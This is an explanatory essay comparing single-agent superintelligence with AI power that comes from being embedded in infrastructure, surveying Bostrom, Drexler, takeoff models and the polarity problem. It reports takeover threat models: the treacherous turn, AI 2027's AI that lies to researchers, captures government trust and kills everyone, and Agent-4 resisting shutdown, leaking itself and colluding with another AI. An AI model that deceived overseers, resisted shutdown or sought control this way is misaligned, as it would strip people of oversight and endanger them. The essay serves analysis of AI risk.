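# Superintelligence as power embedded in infrastructure, compared with a single dominant agent

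## The two pictures and what separates them

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks. Many people who study its risks think it could come to shape the world, but they disagree about how. In one picture, an AI can outwit every government. It plans better than their ministries, finds the weak points in their networks before they do, and gets its way because nobody can stop it. In the other, governments can't stop using an AI because their tax offices, hospitals and army supply lines all run on it. Switching it off would bring a country to a halt within days, even though the AI may be no cleverer than the officials who work with it.

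Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas observe in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that for decades people usually imagined superintelligence as a "single, titanic mind", a view they reject. In the single-agent picture, the main danger or influence comes from one AI system that outstrips all others. In the embedded-power picture, AI's influence comes mainly from its place in the systems that societies depend on. The two pictures differ on several points at once, which is one reason their supporters tend not to address each other's arguments.

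### Superintelligence, agents and singletons

Definitions of superintelligence differ mostly in which humans they compare it with. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), compares it with large organisations rather than individuals. Under the report's definition, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays one board game better than any human, does not qualify because the superiority has to hold across virtually all domains.

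The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, makes the much broader claim that superintelligence already exists. The abstract of Weyl's 2025 Berkman Klein Center talk, *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, names religions, corporations, markets and democracies as the real superintelligences. According to the Harvard Gazette's account of the talk, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl considers them superintelligences because they all show capabilities that humans do not have on their own.

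Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, accepts part of this. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because that kind of work divides well among many people. But a large company playing Go in 2010 would have done little better than its strongest player, and companies think no faster than their staff. They also face rivals and governments that are just as clever. No existing corporation comes close to meeting the standard of Genewein and colleagues. Weyl's claim is more useful as a point about power than as a definition, since institutions already do things that no person inside them could do or stop alone.

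An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. Whether a system is an agent is a separate question from how capable it is. A mediocre program that books a trip and pays for it is an agent, even though a superb forecaster that only answers questions is not. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accordingly treat capability, autonomy, access to outside systems and persistence as separate factors in how severe a risk becomes. They add that fairly limited systems can be hard to control once people deploy them widely enough or connect them to consequential decisions.

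Much of the vocabulary of the single-agent picture comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the top level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

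A singleton could be an AI, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Bostrom even counts a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers give each other preferential treatment, provided that it ends up coordinating the behaviour of the whole world. A singleton may contain a great variety of people and groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does.

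Singletons may be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. A bad one would lack the checks that limit the damage when one state among many goes wrong, because no competitor could overtake it, its people would have nowhere to emigrate, and it would have no better-run country to copy. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and named a decisive lead in AI as one route.

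The same paper contains an idea surprisingly close to the embedded-power picture. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine might hold the top position almost undetectably, enforcing certain background conditions such as security while the world's inhabitants went about their business.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the related term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Such an advantage depends on the situation, according to the 2020 entry on the term at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might be quite inadequate now.

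Serious versions of the single-agent picture therefore require only a system that is far enough ahead of everyone who might resist it, not an all-knowing one. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligent system. To show how capable an AI could be without knowing everything, a contribution to the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience* describes one that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart people, all working together and each at a hundred times human speed.

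World domination is also a stricter condition than catastrophe, because an AI that wrecked human civilisation but was destroyed in the same attack would have caused a catastrophe without dominating the world.

### Infrastructure and embedded power

The idea of infrastructure behind the embedded-power picture comes from research on how people adopt and rely on large technical systems. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, developed their definition while studying software that failed to become infrastructure. The Worm Community System offered the roughly 1,400 biologists who studied one species of nematode a shared library of genetic maps, research notes and directories. Over about three years, Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories and interviewed more than 100 biologists. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on to it, and many turned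 to the new World Wide Web instead.

Star and Ruhleder recognise infrastructure by eight features, and what the worm system lacked is among them. Infrastructure sits inside other structures, social arrangements and technologies. It supports tasks without anyone having to reassemble it each time, and it reaches beyond a single site or event. Newcomers to a community learn to take it for granted. It shapes the community's habits and is shaped by them, and it connects to other tools through standards. It grows on top of what already exists, as optical fibres run along old railway lines. People hardly notice it until it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

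These features describe a relation between a system and the people around it, so the same system can be infrastructure for one person and not for another. The water supply is infrastructure for a cook who relies on it to make dinner, but not for a plumber who is repairing it. Star and Ruhleder therefore prefer to ask when something is infrastructure rather than what infrastructure is.

The question applies readily to AI. A student who drafts essays with a chatbot can switch to another tomorrow, but a benefits agency that has rebuilt its procedures around one model cannot. Drawing on Star and Ruhleder, Herrera (2026) says in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that a system becomes infrastructural when others organise their practices around it, when taking part in some activity depends on access to it, and when replacing it would cause significant disruption.

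An AI system becomes embedded in an organisation through fairly mundane steps. Managers redesign procedures around what the AI produces, staff become expert at working with it, and engineers build other tools on the assumption that it will keep running. When the organisation considers a replacement, modifying the existing system is easier than rethinking the work. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call the result "infrastructural embeddedness".

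Embedded power is the influence that a system, or whoever controls it, has because other people and institutions have organised their work around it and would find it very difficult to replace. It comes in degrees, the most extreme being lock-in, where removing a system is so difficult that its users keep it even when they would prefer not to. Since working infrastructure attracts little attention, people may not know how much they depend on it until something fails.

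### Four questions that the debate runs together

Defenders of either picture usually answer four questions together: how many decision-makers there are, how fast change comes, whether power comes from ability or position, and who holds that power. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The number of decision-makers can differ from the number of machines. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. They sketch one possible future in which the near-identical members of vast collectives constantly share knowledge, and another in which very diverse systems organise themselves through something like a market. A tightly coordinated collective could amount to one decision-maker. A population of diverse systems looks more like a multipolar world, where there are several powerful actors and none dominates.

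Evans and colleagues expect the plural outcome, with intelligence growing like a city, and they warn that fear of a monolithic AI leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. But their argument is mostly about where intelligence comes from, and intelligence that comes from many sources could still have a single agent directing it. Patchwork AGI, the idea that general ability could arise from many narrower AI agents working together, also leaves open whether anyone or anything directs the whole.

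The speed of progress also doesn't determine whether one system dominates. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether transformation would take months or decades. Rapid progress produces a dominant system only if rivals cannot keep up, and gradual progress does not rule one out. The EA Forum entry's further reading includes a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo whose title summarizes the second point, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* ("soft takeoff" usually means a gradual rise in AI ability). Embedding can also happen quickly. A software company can put AI into thousands of offices with one update, although the dependence that makes it hard to remove probably takes longer to develop, because old skills have to fade and old procedures have to fall out of use.

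To separate ability from position, suppose that an equally capable rival appears tomorrow. It would weaken power that rests on ability, because it could do the same things. It would hardly affect power that rests on position, because nobody would yet have organised their work around it. The QWERTY keyboard, one of Star and Ruhleder's examples, is an almost pure case of position. Generations of typists learned it and later keyboards inherited its limitations, though the layout itself has no ability. The Worm Community System was the reverse, a tool that users praised but few came to depend on.

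Herrera connects position with the political economist Susan Strange's theory of structural power, the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others act, as opposed to direct influence over particular decisions. Ability and position can reinforce each other, because a better system attracts users and, in Herrera's scheme, infrastructure affects who can build capable AI. But they require different evidence, since a test of how well a model plans doesn't measure how long a hospital could manage without it.

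In the embedded-power picture, who holds the power can vary. Sometimes it is clearly a state. The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and almost every other country reaches that AI through interfaces and cloud services. In other cases, the company that owns the model holds the power.

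Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems hold power themselves, as a fourth kind of actor beside people, the state and enterprises. Their criterion is practical and makes no claim about consciousness. An entity counts as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around its operations, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass it. One of their examples is a bank that freezes an account because of an automated fraud alert. This example gives the argument limited support, because the bank chose the software and could presumably change the alert threshold. The argument is stronger where an institution has lost the staff or knowledge to do without the system's judgement.

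It is also possible that no one holds this power. Weyl counts markets among the superintelligences, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see a market as a mechanism through which many actors coordinate, not as an actor itself. If dependence on AI spreads as a market does, through thousands of separate purchases, people could lose influence without anyone gaining control of the result. This possibility is central to the worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation.

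The answers combine in more ways than the two pictures suggest. The cases below are illustrations, and the pace in each could be different.

| Case | Decision-makers at the top | Pace | Source of power | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI outwits every government and takes control | One | Fast | Ability | The AI |
| One AI becomes dominant because everything runs on it | One | Slow | Position | The AI |
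| A company's lead in AI lets it dictate terms to every state | One | Fast | Ability | A company |
| A state controls the AI that other states need | Several | Slow to build, quick to use | Position | A state |
| Institutions everywhere depend on many AI systems and cannot remove them | Many | Slow | Position | Nobody |

An AI that becomes dominant because everything runs on it is hard to assign to either picture, since it starts as embedded power and ends as a singleton. Bostrom's two conditions for a singleton help to show what would have to happen in between. A system on which every ministry depends already has some protection against threats to its existence, and it may have acquired that protection without planning to. To gain effective control over taxation or territory as well, it would have to use its position to steer decisions towards a goal of its own, which would make it an agent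 as well as infrastructure. If the goal belonged to the company or government behind the system, the outcome might still be a singleton, but the AI would not be in charge.

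## The argument that one system will dominate

The case for expecting a single dominant AI is a chain of claims about research, rivalry and power. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, supplied most of the links, and later writers have strengthened some and done without others. In order, the premises are:

1. AI becomes able to do the research that produces better AI.
2. Once it does, improvement speeds up.
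3. The leading project's advantage grows faster than its rivals can copy it.
4. A large enough advantage in ability gives its holder the means to take control, even against organised resistance.
5. The leader uses those means.

If all five premises hold, the result is a singleton run by an AI or by whoever controls it. But someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion a chance of about one in three.

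### Why progress might speed up

The first premise goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it has begun in a small way. Genewein and colleagues cite AI systems that found better circuits for production chips and faster ways to multiply matrices, which is the main arithmetic in neural networks. They think the automation of AI research has only just started.

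It is less obvious that progress would then speed up, because the problems may get harder as fast as the researchers get better. Bostrom put both effects into one fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. When AI supplies the design effort, optimisation power grows with the AI's ability. Suppose the two grow in proportion. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls steadily as ability rises, each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth is then hyperbolic and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, so in practice the equation stops being accurate before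 then. If recalcitrance rises, growth is slower than exponential.

In Bostrom's hyperbolic model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, treats these figures as a measure of how much people must believe to accept the argument. Many things grow very fast only for a while. For example, a 1960 model of hyperbolic population growth projected an infinite number of people in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the world's population would level off at around 11 billion.

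Research also tends to get harder. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Chipmakers kept up their regular doublings between 1971 and 2014 only by spending vastly more, because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the cause is the problems themselves rather than the people working on them, so AI researchers would face it too. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole process runs only about ten times faster. Ability may also grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains.

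Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, reply that a weaker version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. They also argue that the strong version is plausible for machine learning, depending on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If that number is above one, AI that improves its own software does so faster and faster, but if it is below one, the process fades. One of their ranges for the number, after a reader corrected a misprint in the draft, is 0.82 to 2.42, so either outcome is possible.

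Their default model also assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in line with computing power. A commenter on the draft thought this a big assumption, since copies of one model have the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that a laboratory that could duplicate Ava, an imaginary star engineer, would do better than one that had to keep hiring, because each new recruit would tend to be weaker than the last. The commenter accepted this for the first few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory". Nobody knows how many copies it would take for groupthink to become a problem.

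Thorstad's evidence is strongest against growth that continues across many orders of magnitude. It is much weaker against a short burst, and Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The point about linear gains is also weaker now, since Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 international review that found accelerating performance on many AI benchmarks. They expect hyperbolic growth to bend into an S-shaped curve eventually, at a height nobody can yet predict. A short burst might still be enough for one system to dominate, provided that it put one project far ahead of the others.

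### When a lead widens

Fast progress doesn't increase the leader's advantage if it helps everyone equally. To see when it does, suppose two projects follow the same growth curve, with the follower L months behind. Let C be capability, meaning whatever feeds back into AI research.

If the leader and the follower both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant. If capability doubles every 3.6 months and the leader is three months ahead, the leader has 2^(3/3.6) times the follower's capability, or about 1.8 times, and will still have about 1.8 times as much in five years. The absolute gap grows, but only at the same rate as their capabilities.

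For hyperbolic growth, choose units so that

dC/dt = C^(1+e)

where e is greater than zero and measures how strongly each gain speeds up the next. With e = 0 this would be exponential growth again. The solution is

C(t) = [e(T − t)]^(−1/e)

where T is the time at which the leader's curve diverges. The follower's curve has the same shape and diverges at T + L. Dividing one by the other gives

leader / follower = [(T + L − t) / (T − t)]^(1/e)

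As T approaches, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero while the top shrinks only to L, so the ratio grows without limit. The follower is still exactly L months behind, but the leader completes more doublings in that time than it did earlier.

| Months before T | Exponential, 3-month lag | Hyperbolic, e = 1, 3-month lag | Hyperbolic, e = 1, 1-month lag | Hyperbolic, e = 0.5, 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
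| 12 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

A year before T, the three-month lead with e = 1 is smaller than the exponential one. It becomes large only near T, where the model is least believable. If growth levelled off one month before T, the leader's advantage would peak at four times, and the follower would reach the same plateau three months later. So a widening lead gives the leader a temporary advantage, which lasts about as long as the original lag unless the leader uses it to stop its rivals. If research gets harder quickly enough to make e negative, the ratio between leader and follower shrinks towards one.

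The model leaves out copying. A follower that learns from the leader's publications, products or former staff will shorten its lag. If the lag were three months at twelve months before T and a quarter of a month at one month before T, the ratio would be 1.25 at both dates and the lead would not have widened. Theft could remove most of the lag overnight, because the numbers that make up a trained model fit in a file.

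Both projects also need chips and electricity, and software can't do much to speed up the construction of a chip factory. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective computing power into better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, and an AI that does only cognitive work can directly speed up only the last. These limits slow both projects, but they could still help a leader that attracts most of the investment and buys most of the chips.

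### Whether one project can stay ahead

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any project would get so far in front. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson, debating the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, predicted a gradual revolution like the agricultural and industrial ones. Many people would improve many technologies over decades, each improvement giving others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, explained that on views like this, no single project is likely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, trade and theft spread each project's discoveries, and weaker rivals can form a coalition against the frontrunner.

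Kokotajlo replied that a leader might not need a sudden jump. In the industrial era, a technological lead of thirty years was plausibly enough to defeat anyone. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of ten to a hundred, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two projects speed up equally, the leader's lead in ideas grows, but its lead in time stays the same. If most of the speed-up comes from public research, which helps both projects, the lead in ideas still grows a little while the lead in time shrinks dramatically. A project with 90 private ideas is three years ahead if its rivals gain 30 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead if they gain 300 a year.

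This correction weakens the third premise more than doubts about growth rates do. The hyperbolic formula produces a widening lead only when each project relies only on its own discoveries, and it applies less as projects share more of them. A project that does a large part of the world's research itself is an exception. Kokotajlo guessed that one corporation that started with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research would probably have enough. A leader could also keep its discoveries secret, attract the best staff, or lobby for regulations that slow its competitors.

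Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts an abrupt change for a different reason. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that could take over the world, somebody will have built a less capable one that is already extremely useful. He therefore expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even the four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. If he is right, the first AI capable of dominating today's world would appear in a world where armies, companies and other AI systems had already adapted.

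Those who expect a jump often point to human evolution, in which fairly small changes from other apes led to science and cities. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. He admits that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to this pattern of gradual progress.

Gradual change doesn't guarantee a balance of power. Kokotajlo quotes a remark in which Christiano accepts that a major state could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Christiano doubts that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answers that a company need not fight the United States if it can gain control of the government through lobbying and activism, helped by its technology.

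### The polarity problem

Even a lead that never widens could be decisive if attacking is faster than defending. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein use this idea to estimate whether one superintelligent AI will prevail or several will coexist, a question they call the polarity problem.

Their simplest model has two AIs. Each goes through a takeoff, which begins when it comes into existence and ends when it is free to pursue its goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. The first AI then prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, while the second prepares a defence that would make it safe. With AT for attack time, DT for defence time and LT for the lag between them, one AI prevails if

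AT < LT + DT

The length of the takeoff appears on both sides and cancels out, so in this model a slow takeoff is no better for the follower than a fast one unless it also shortens the lag.

Nobody knows these three times, but beliefs about their order are enough to estimate a minimum probability that one AI prevails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag (LT) to last months, and attack (AT) and defence (DT) to take days, with defence quicker. This person might give a probability of 0.70 to LT > AT > DT, 0.20 to LT > DT > AT, and 0.02 in total to the two orders in which defence takes longest. The leader wins in all these cases, so the probability that one AI prevails is at least 0.92. In the remaining 0.08, attack takes longest, and the result depends on whether it takes longer than lag and defence combined.

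Attaching a probability distribution to each time gives a more exact answer, but that answer is very sensitive to the times chosen. Suppose each time has a spread of a few days. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the leader is practically certain to win. If the lag averages 15 days and the attack 30, with the same defence time, the leader's chance of winning falls to about 0.003. People still have to choose these values themselves, but the method makes their assumptions explicit.

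Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw partly on cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find nearly all of them, so small efforts tend to favour attack. Larger efforts may favour defence. They expect the follower's lag behind the leader to shrink as more developers enter the field and fill the gaps between levels of capability. Scarce resources would also help the follower. Suppose attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50, and the lag is 51 days. The follower's defence is ready after 101 days, so the leader wins by one day. If scarcity makes attack and defence take 50% longer but the lag stays the same, attack takes 150 days and the follower's defence is ready after 126, so the follower survives.

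In more elaborate versions of the model, the AIs weigh the consequences and are unsure which of them is ahead. An AI that may be behind has good reason to defend itself before it attacks anyone. Additional rivals matter even more, because the leader has to beat all of them. If it had a 0.92 chance of beating each of five rivals and the outcomes were independent, its chance of beating all five would be 0.66. Having to divide its resources among five attacks would lower that chance further.

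The assumption that AIs will fight rather than bargain is more doubtful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that the follower could not trust a leader that would still gain from attacking after any concession. Governments or other AIs might be able to enforce a bargain between the two, a possibility the basic model leaves out.

The model also covers only contests between AIs. Its inventors think it doesn't fit a conflict with humanity well, because lag and takeoff have no natural meaning for people, and because disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. An AI that had disabled all its rivals would still have to deal with several billion people and their institutions.

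### From ability to control

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks Bostrom's argument fails here because it assumes that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes this objection. Everyday experience gives it some support, since the most intelligent people in a country seldom govern it.

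It would be hard for one system to take control through economic success alone. If a project with a budget of a billion dollars became ten thousand times more productive, its output would be worth ten trillion dollars, roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. A developer with a larger budget would need a smaller gain to reach that output, but it could hardly grow that much before governments noticed. Most versions of the argument therefore also rely on hacking, persuasion or new weapons.

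Supporters of the argument often cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as a precedent. A few hundred soldiers brought down empires of millions with no technology that looks miraculous today, though European diseases and many thousands of local allies helped them. Supporters reply that an AI could also recruit allies, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. This is reasonable, but it makes control depend on what people do as well as on the AI's ability.

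Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid much of this difficulty by considering a more capable AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about AI that is "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in *Book review if anyone builds it everyone dies*) and can invent technologies, plot and improve itself. Their warning covers superintelligence built by any company or group, so it doesn't need the third premise, because people could lose to several such AIs as well as to one.

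The argument does need the claim that developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts rocket engineers, who can navigate precisely even to unfamiliar destinations, with AI companies, whose attempts to aim AI at particular values are still closer to alchemy. Engineers can also spend a few more years and try again after a failed space mission, but according to the book, a failed attempt to control a superintelligence could kill everyone.

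The strength of this argument depends on whether weaker systems fail first. If progress is gradual, as Christiano expects, developers should get many chances to catch AI with bad goals while they can still switch it off. Bostrom is pessimistic because an AI without a decisive advantage might hide its plans until nobody could resist, which is known as the treacherous turn. Developers could then learn little from its good behaviour. But the AI would have to judge correctly when it was strong enough, and monitors would have to miss every sign of its plans until then.

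### Using an advantage that states have declined to use

For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to rule the world, though some people wanted it to try. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article drawn from a chapter of Bostrom's book, names John von Neumann and, at times, Bertrand Russell as supporters of a preventive nuclear war. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch plan, under which it would have handed its nuclear capacity to an international agency. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union and its allies would be easily outvoted, and the plan collapsed. Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI in a similar position might not show the same restraint.

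An AI might differ from people and states in its attitude to risk. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a little more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model an attacker's choice by giving victory a value of 1, defeat a value of 0, and continued peace a value of v. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than v. A prosperous state that puts v at 0.9 would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of winning. An AI that wants unlimited resources might regard its present share as almost nothing, put v at 0.01, and attack with little more than a 1 per cent chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend building AIs whose goals have an upper limit, so that total victory would add little to what they already have.

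States also have trouble acting as a single agent. A government planning conquest has to worry about leaks, rebellious allies and factions that dislike the plan, whereas Bostrom expects an AI to be a single coherent entity. That coherence looks less certain if the AI consists of millions of separate instances, as Genewein and colleagues think a superintelligence might. Copies with the same training would probably agree more easily than politicians do, but they would still have to communicate without being caught.

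Bombing twenty Soviet cities would also have been a moral catastrophe and a huge expense. A state or AI that could disarm every other country without killing anyone would face a much easier decision. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it, perhaps for a bloodless change of regime, because waiting means giving up the advantage. That incentive applies to people as much as to machines, and it would be stronger than in the 1940s if the lead lasted months instead of four years.

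All of this assumes that the AI has far-reaching aims of its own. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, lists two theses that support this assumption. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's cognitive ability doesn't determine its final goals, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some of the same steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, are useful for very different goals. The second thesis implies that many AIs would have a reason to want more power, but it doesn't show that this reason would outweigh the risk of losing or any restraint developers had built in.

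### A mixed case

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a month-by-month story, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They later explained that, when they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level general AI to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later.

In the story, an American company named OpenBrain focuses on AI that can do AI research, while its rivals are three to nine months behind. One of its early models makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, the next makes it three times as fast, and the multiplier eventually reaches 2,000. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that this growth has limits. If human researchers would reach diminishing returns after five to ten years, AI working a hundred times faster would reach them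 in 18 to 37 days.

China steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays only a few months behind. By then OpenBrain's AI has developed goals of its own and is working to pass them on to its successors. When researchers find evidence that it has been lying to them, the company and the government have to choose between slowing down and continuing to race.

If they race, the government deploys the AI throughout the military and among policymakers. The AI uses the competition with China to argue for wider deployment, and it is persuasive enough to discredit its opponents. Persuading people is not very difficult, according to the summary of AI 2027, because they already want to deploy it. The AI soon has so much influence over the government that a shutdown is very unlikely. It helps the country build a large robot industry, and once it has enough robots to manage without people, it kills everyone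 with a biological weapon.

If they slow down, outside researchers help build a superintelligence that serves a committee of company leaders and officials. The committee holds enormous power and happens to use it fairly well. China also has a superintelligence, with goals its makers did not intend, and the American side gives it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

The events in the first three premises happen largely inside a company's data centres, but the fourth depends on offices, military headquarters and factories. An equally capable AI that appeared just before the attack would have less power, because it would lack the robots, the access to government and the trust of officials. In the race ending, the AI turns its ability into control by becoming embedded. A scenario can't show that events would go this way, but even people who expect superintelligence to decide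 humanity's future gave ordinary deployment a large part in this one.

AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), depends even more on embedding. It starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026. In this scenario, OpenBrain's American rivals are now only one month behind. OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, expects its makers to discover its real goals and shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and allies with an AI that already runs most of the work at China's leading developer.

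After the US president orders its shutdown, Agent-4 leaks itself onto the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States wants to dominate them and offers technological and military help if they will run it in their national data centres. In return it would gain computing power, access to infrastructure and the attention of powerful people. Unlike the United States and China, most of these countries have no other advanced models, and Agent-4 counts on this to make them reluctant to give it up.

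## The argument that power comes from embedding

A system can become hard to give up without having a plan like Agent-4's. Few large companies, for example, could pay their staff next month without payroll software. The argument for embedded power starts from this kind of ordinary dependence and makes two claims. The first is that very capable AI will arrive as many services and agents that do particular jobs, with no need for a single agent above them. The second is that people will reorganise their work around these services until they can't easily do without them. Most writers who defend this view concentrate on how AI will arrive and say much less about dependence, although dependence would be the source of the power.

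### Superintelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea in documents that circulated among AI safety researchers from 2016 to 2018, and collected them in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He starts from the premise that people value AI for the tasks it does, such as translating a contract or designing a spacecraft, which he calls services. No single service requires every ability, so nobody has to build one system that has them all.

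Customers will also want new services, and AI could develop them. It would interpret a request, design a system, test it, release it and correct it after complaints. An AI industry that could do this for any request would be as useful as a generally intelligent machine. Drexler calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. In a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he explained that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do any task people routinely do.

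Drexler treats recursive self-improvement in the same way. AI research consists of tasks, such as choosing a network's design or tuning its settings, and AI can take them over one at a time. Progress could become extremely fast even if no system ever rewrote itself. He accepts that AI will do AI research and speed it up, but he sees no reason why this must produce a self-directed agent.

His favourite example is translation. A superb translation system might contain more knowledge of chemistry, law and history than any person has, because the documents it translates cover these subjects in depth. It would still take in a text, produce a translation and stop.

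The services model also changes what counts as an advantage. Bostrom's "superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation, are relative by definition, since an agent has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler distinguishes them from "supercapabilities", which only have to be enormous by present standards. If thousands of organisations can buy superhuman hacking and superhuman defence, nobody has the superpower. Once everyone can buy an ability, having it gives little advantage, and the embedded power that comes from others' dependence matters more.

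Drexler thinks people will probably build dangerous agents unless someone actively prevents it, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He also warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. And if rapid progress depended on one group's private tools, its rivals could fall far behind. His model describes how developers could organise AI, and it is compatible with one company owning nearly all of it.

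Large language models have since complicated this argument, because one model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler's more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the central idea but relies less on separate systems: "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." He compares ambitious AI projects with how people build spacecraft. Planning teams propose alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, other teams carry out tasks with fixed budgets, and monitors report problems. AI could do much of the work in every role. An AI with a bounded task succeeds by finishing on time with few resources, so it has no reason to accumulate power.

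This is a good argument that people could get superintelligent results without a free-running agent. They may not choose to, and Drexler describes his essay as an analysis of options, not a prediction.

### Patchworks and societies

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) turn Drexler's idea into the hypothesis of patchwork AGI. They argue that AGI might first appear in this form, as a "state of affairs" instead of an entity.

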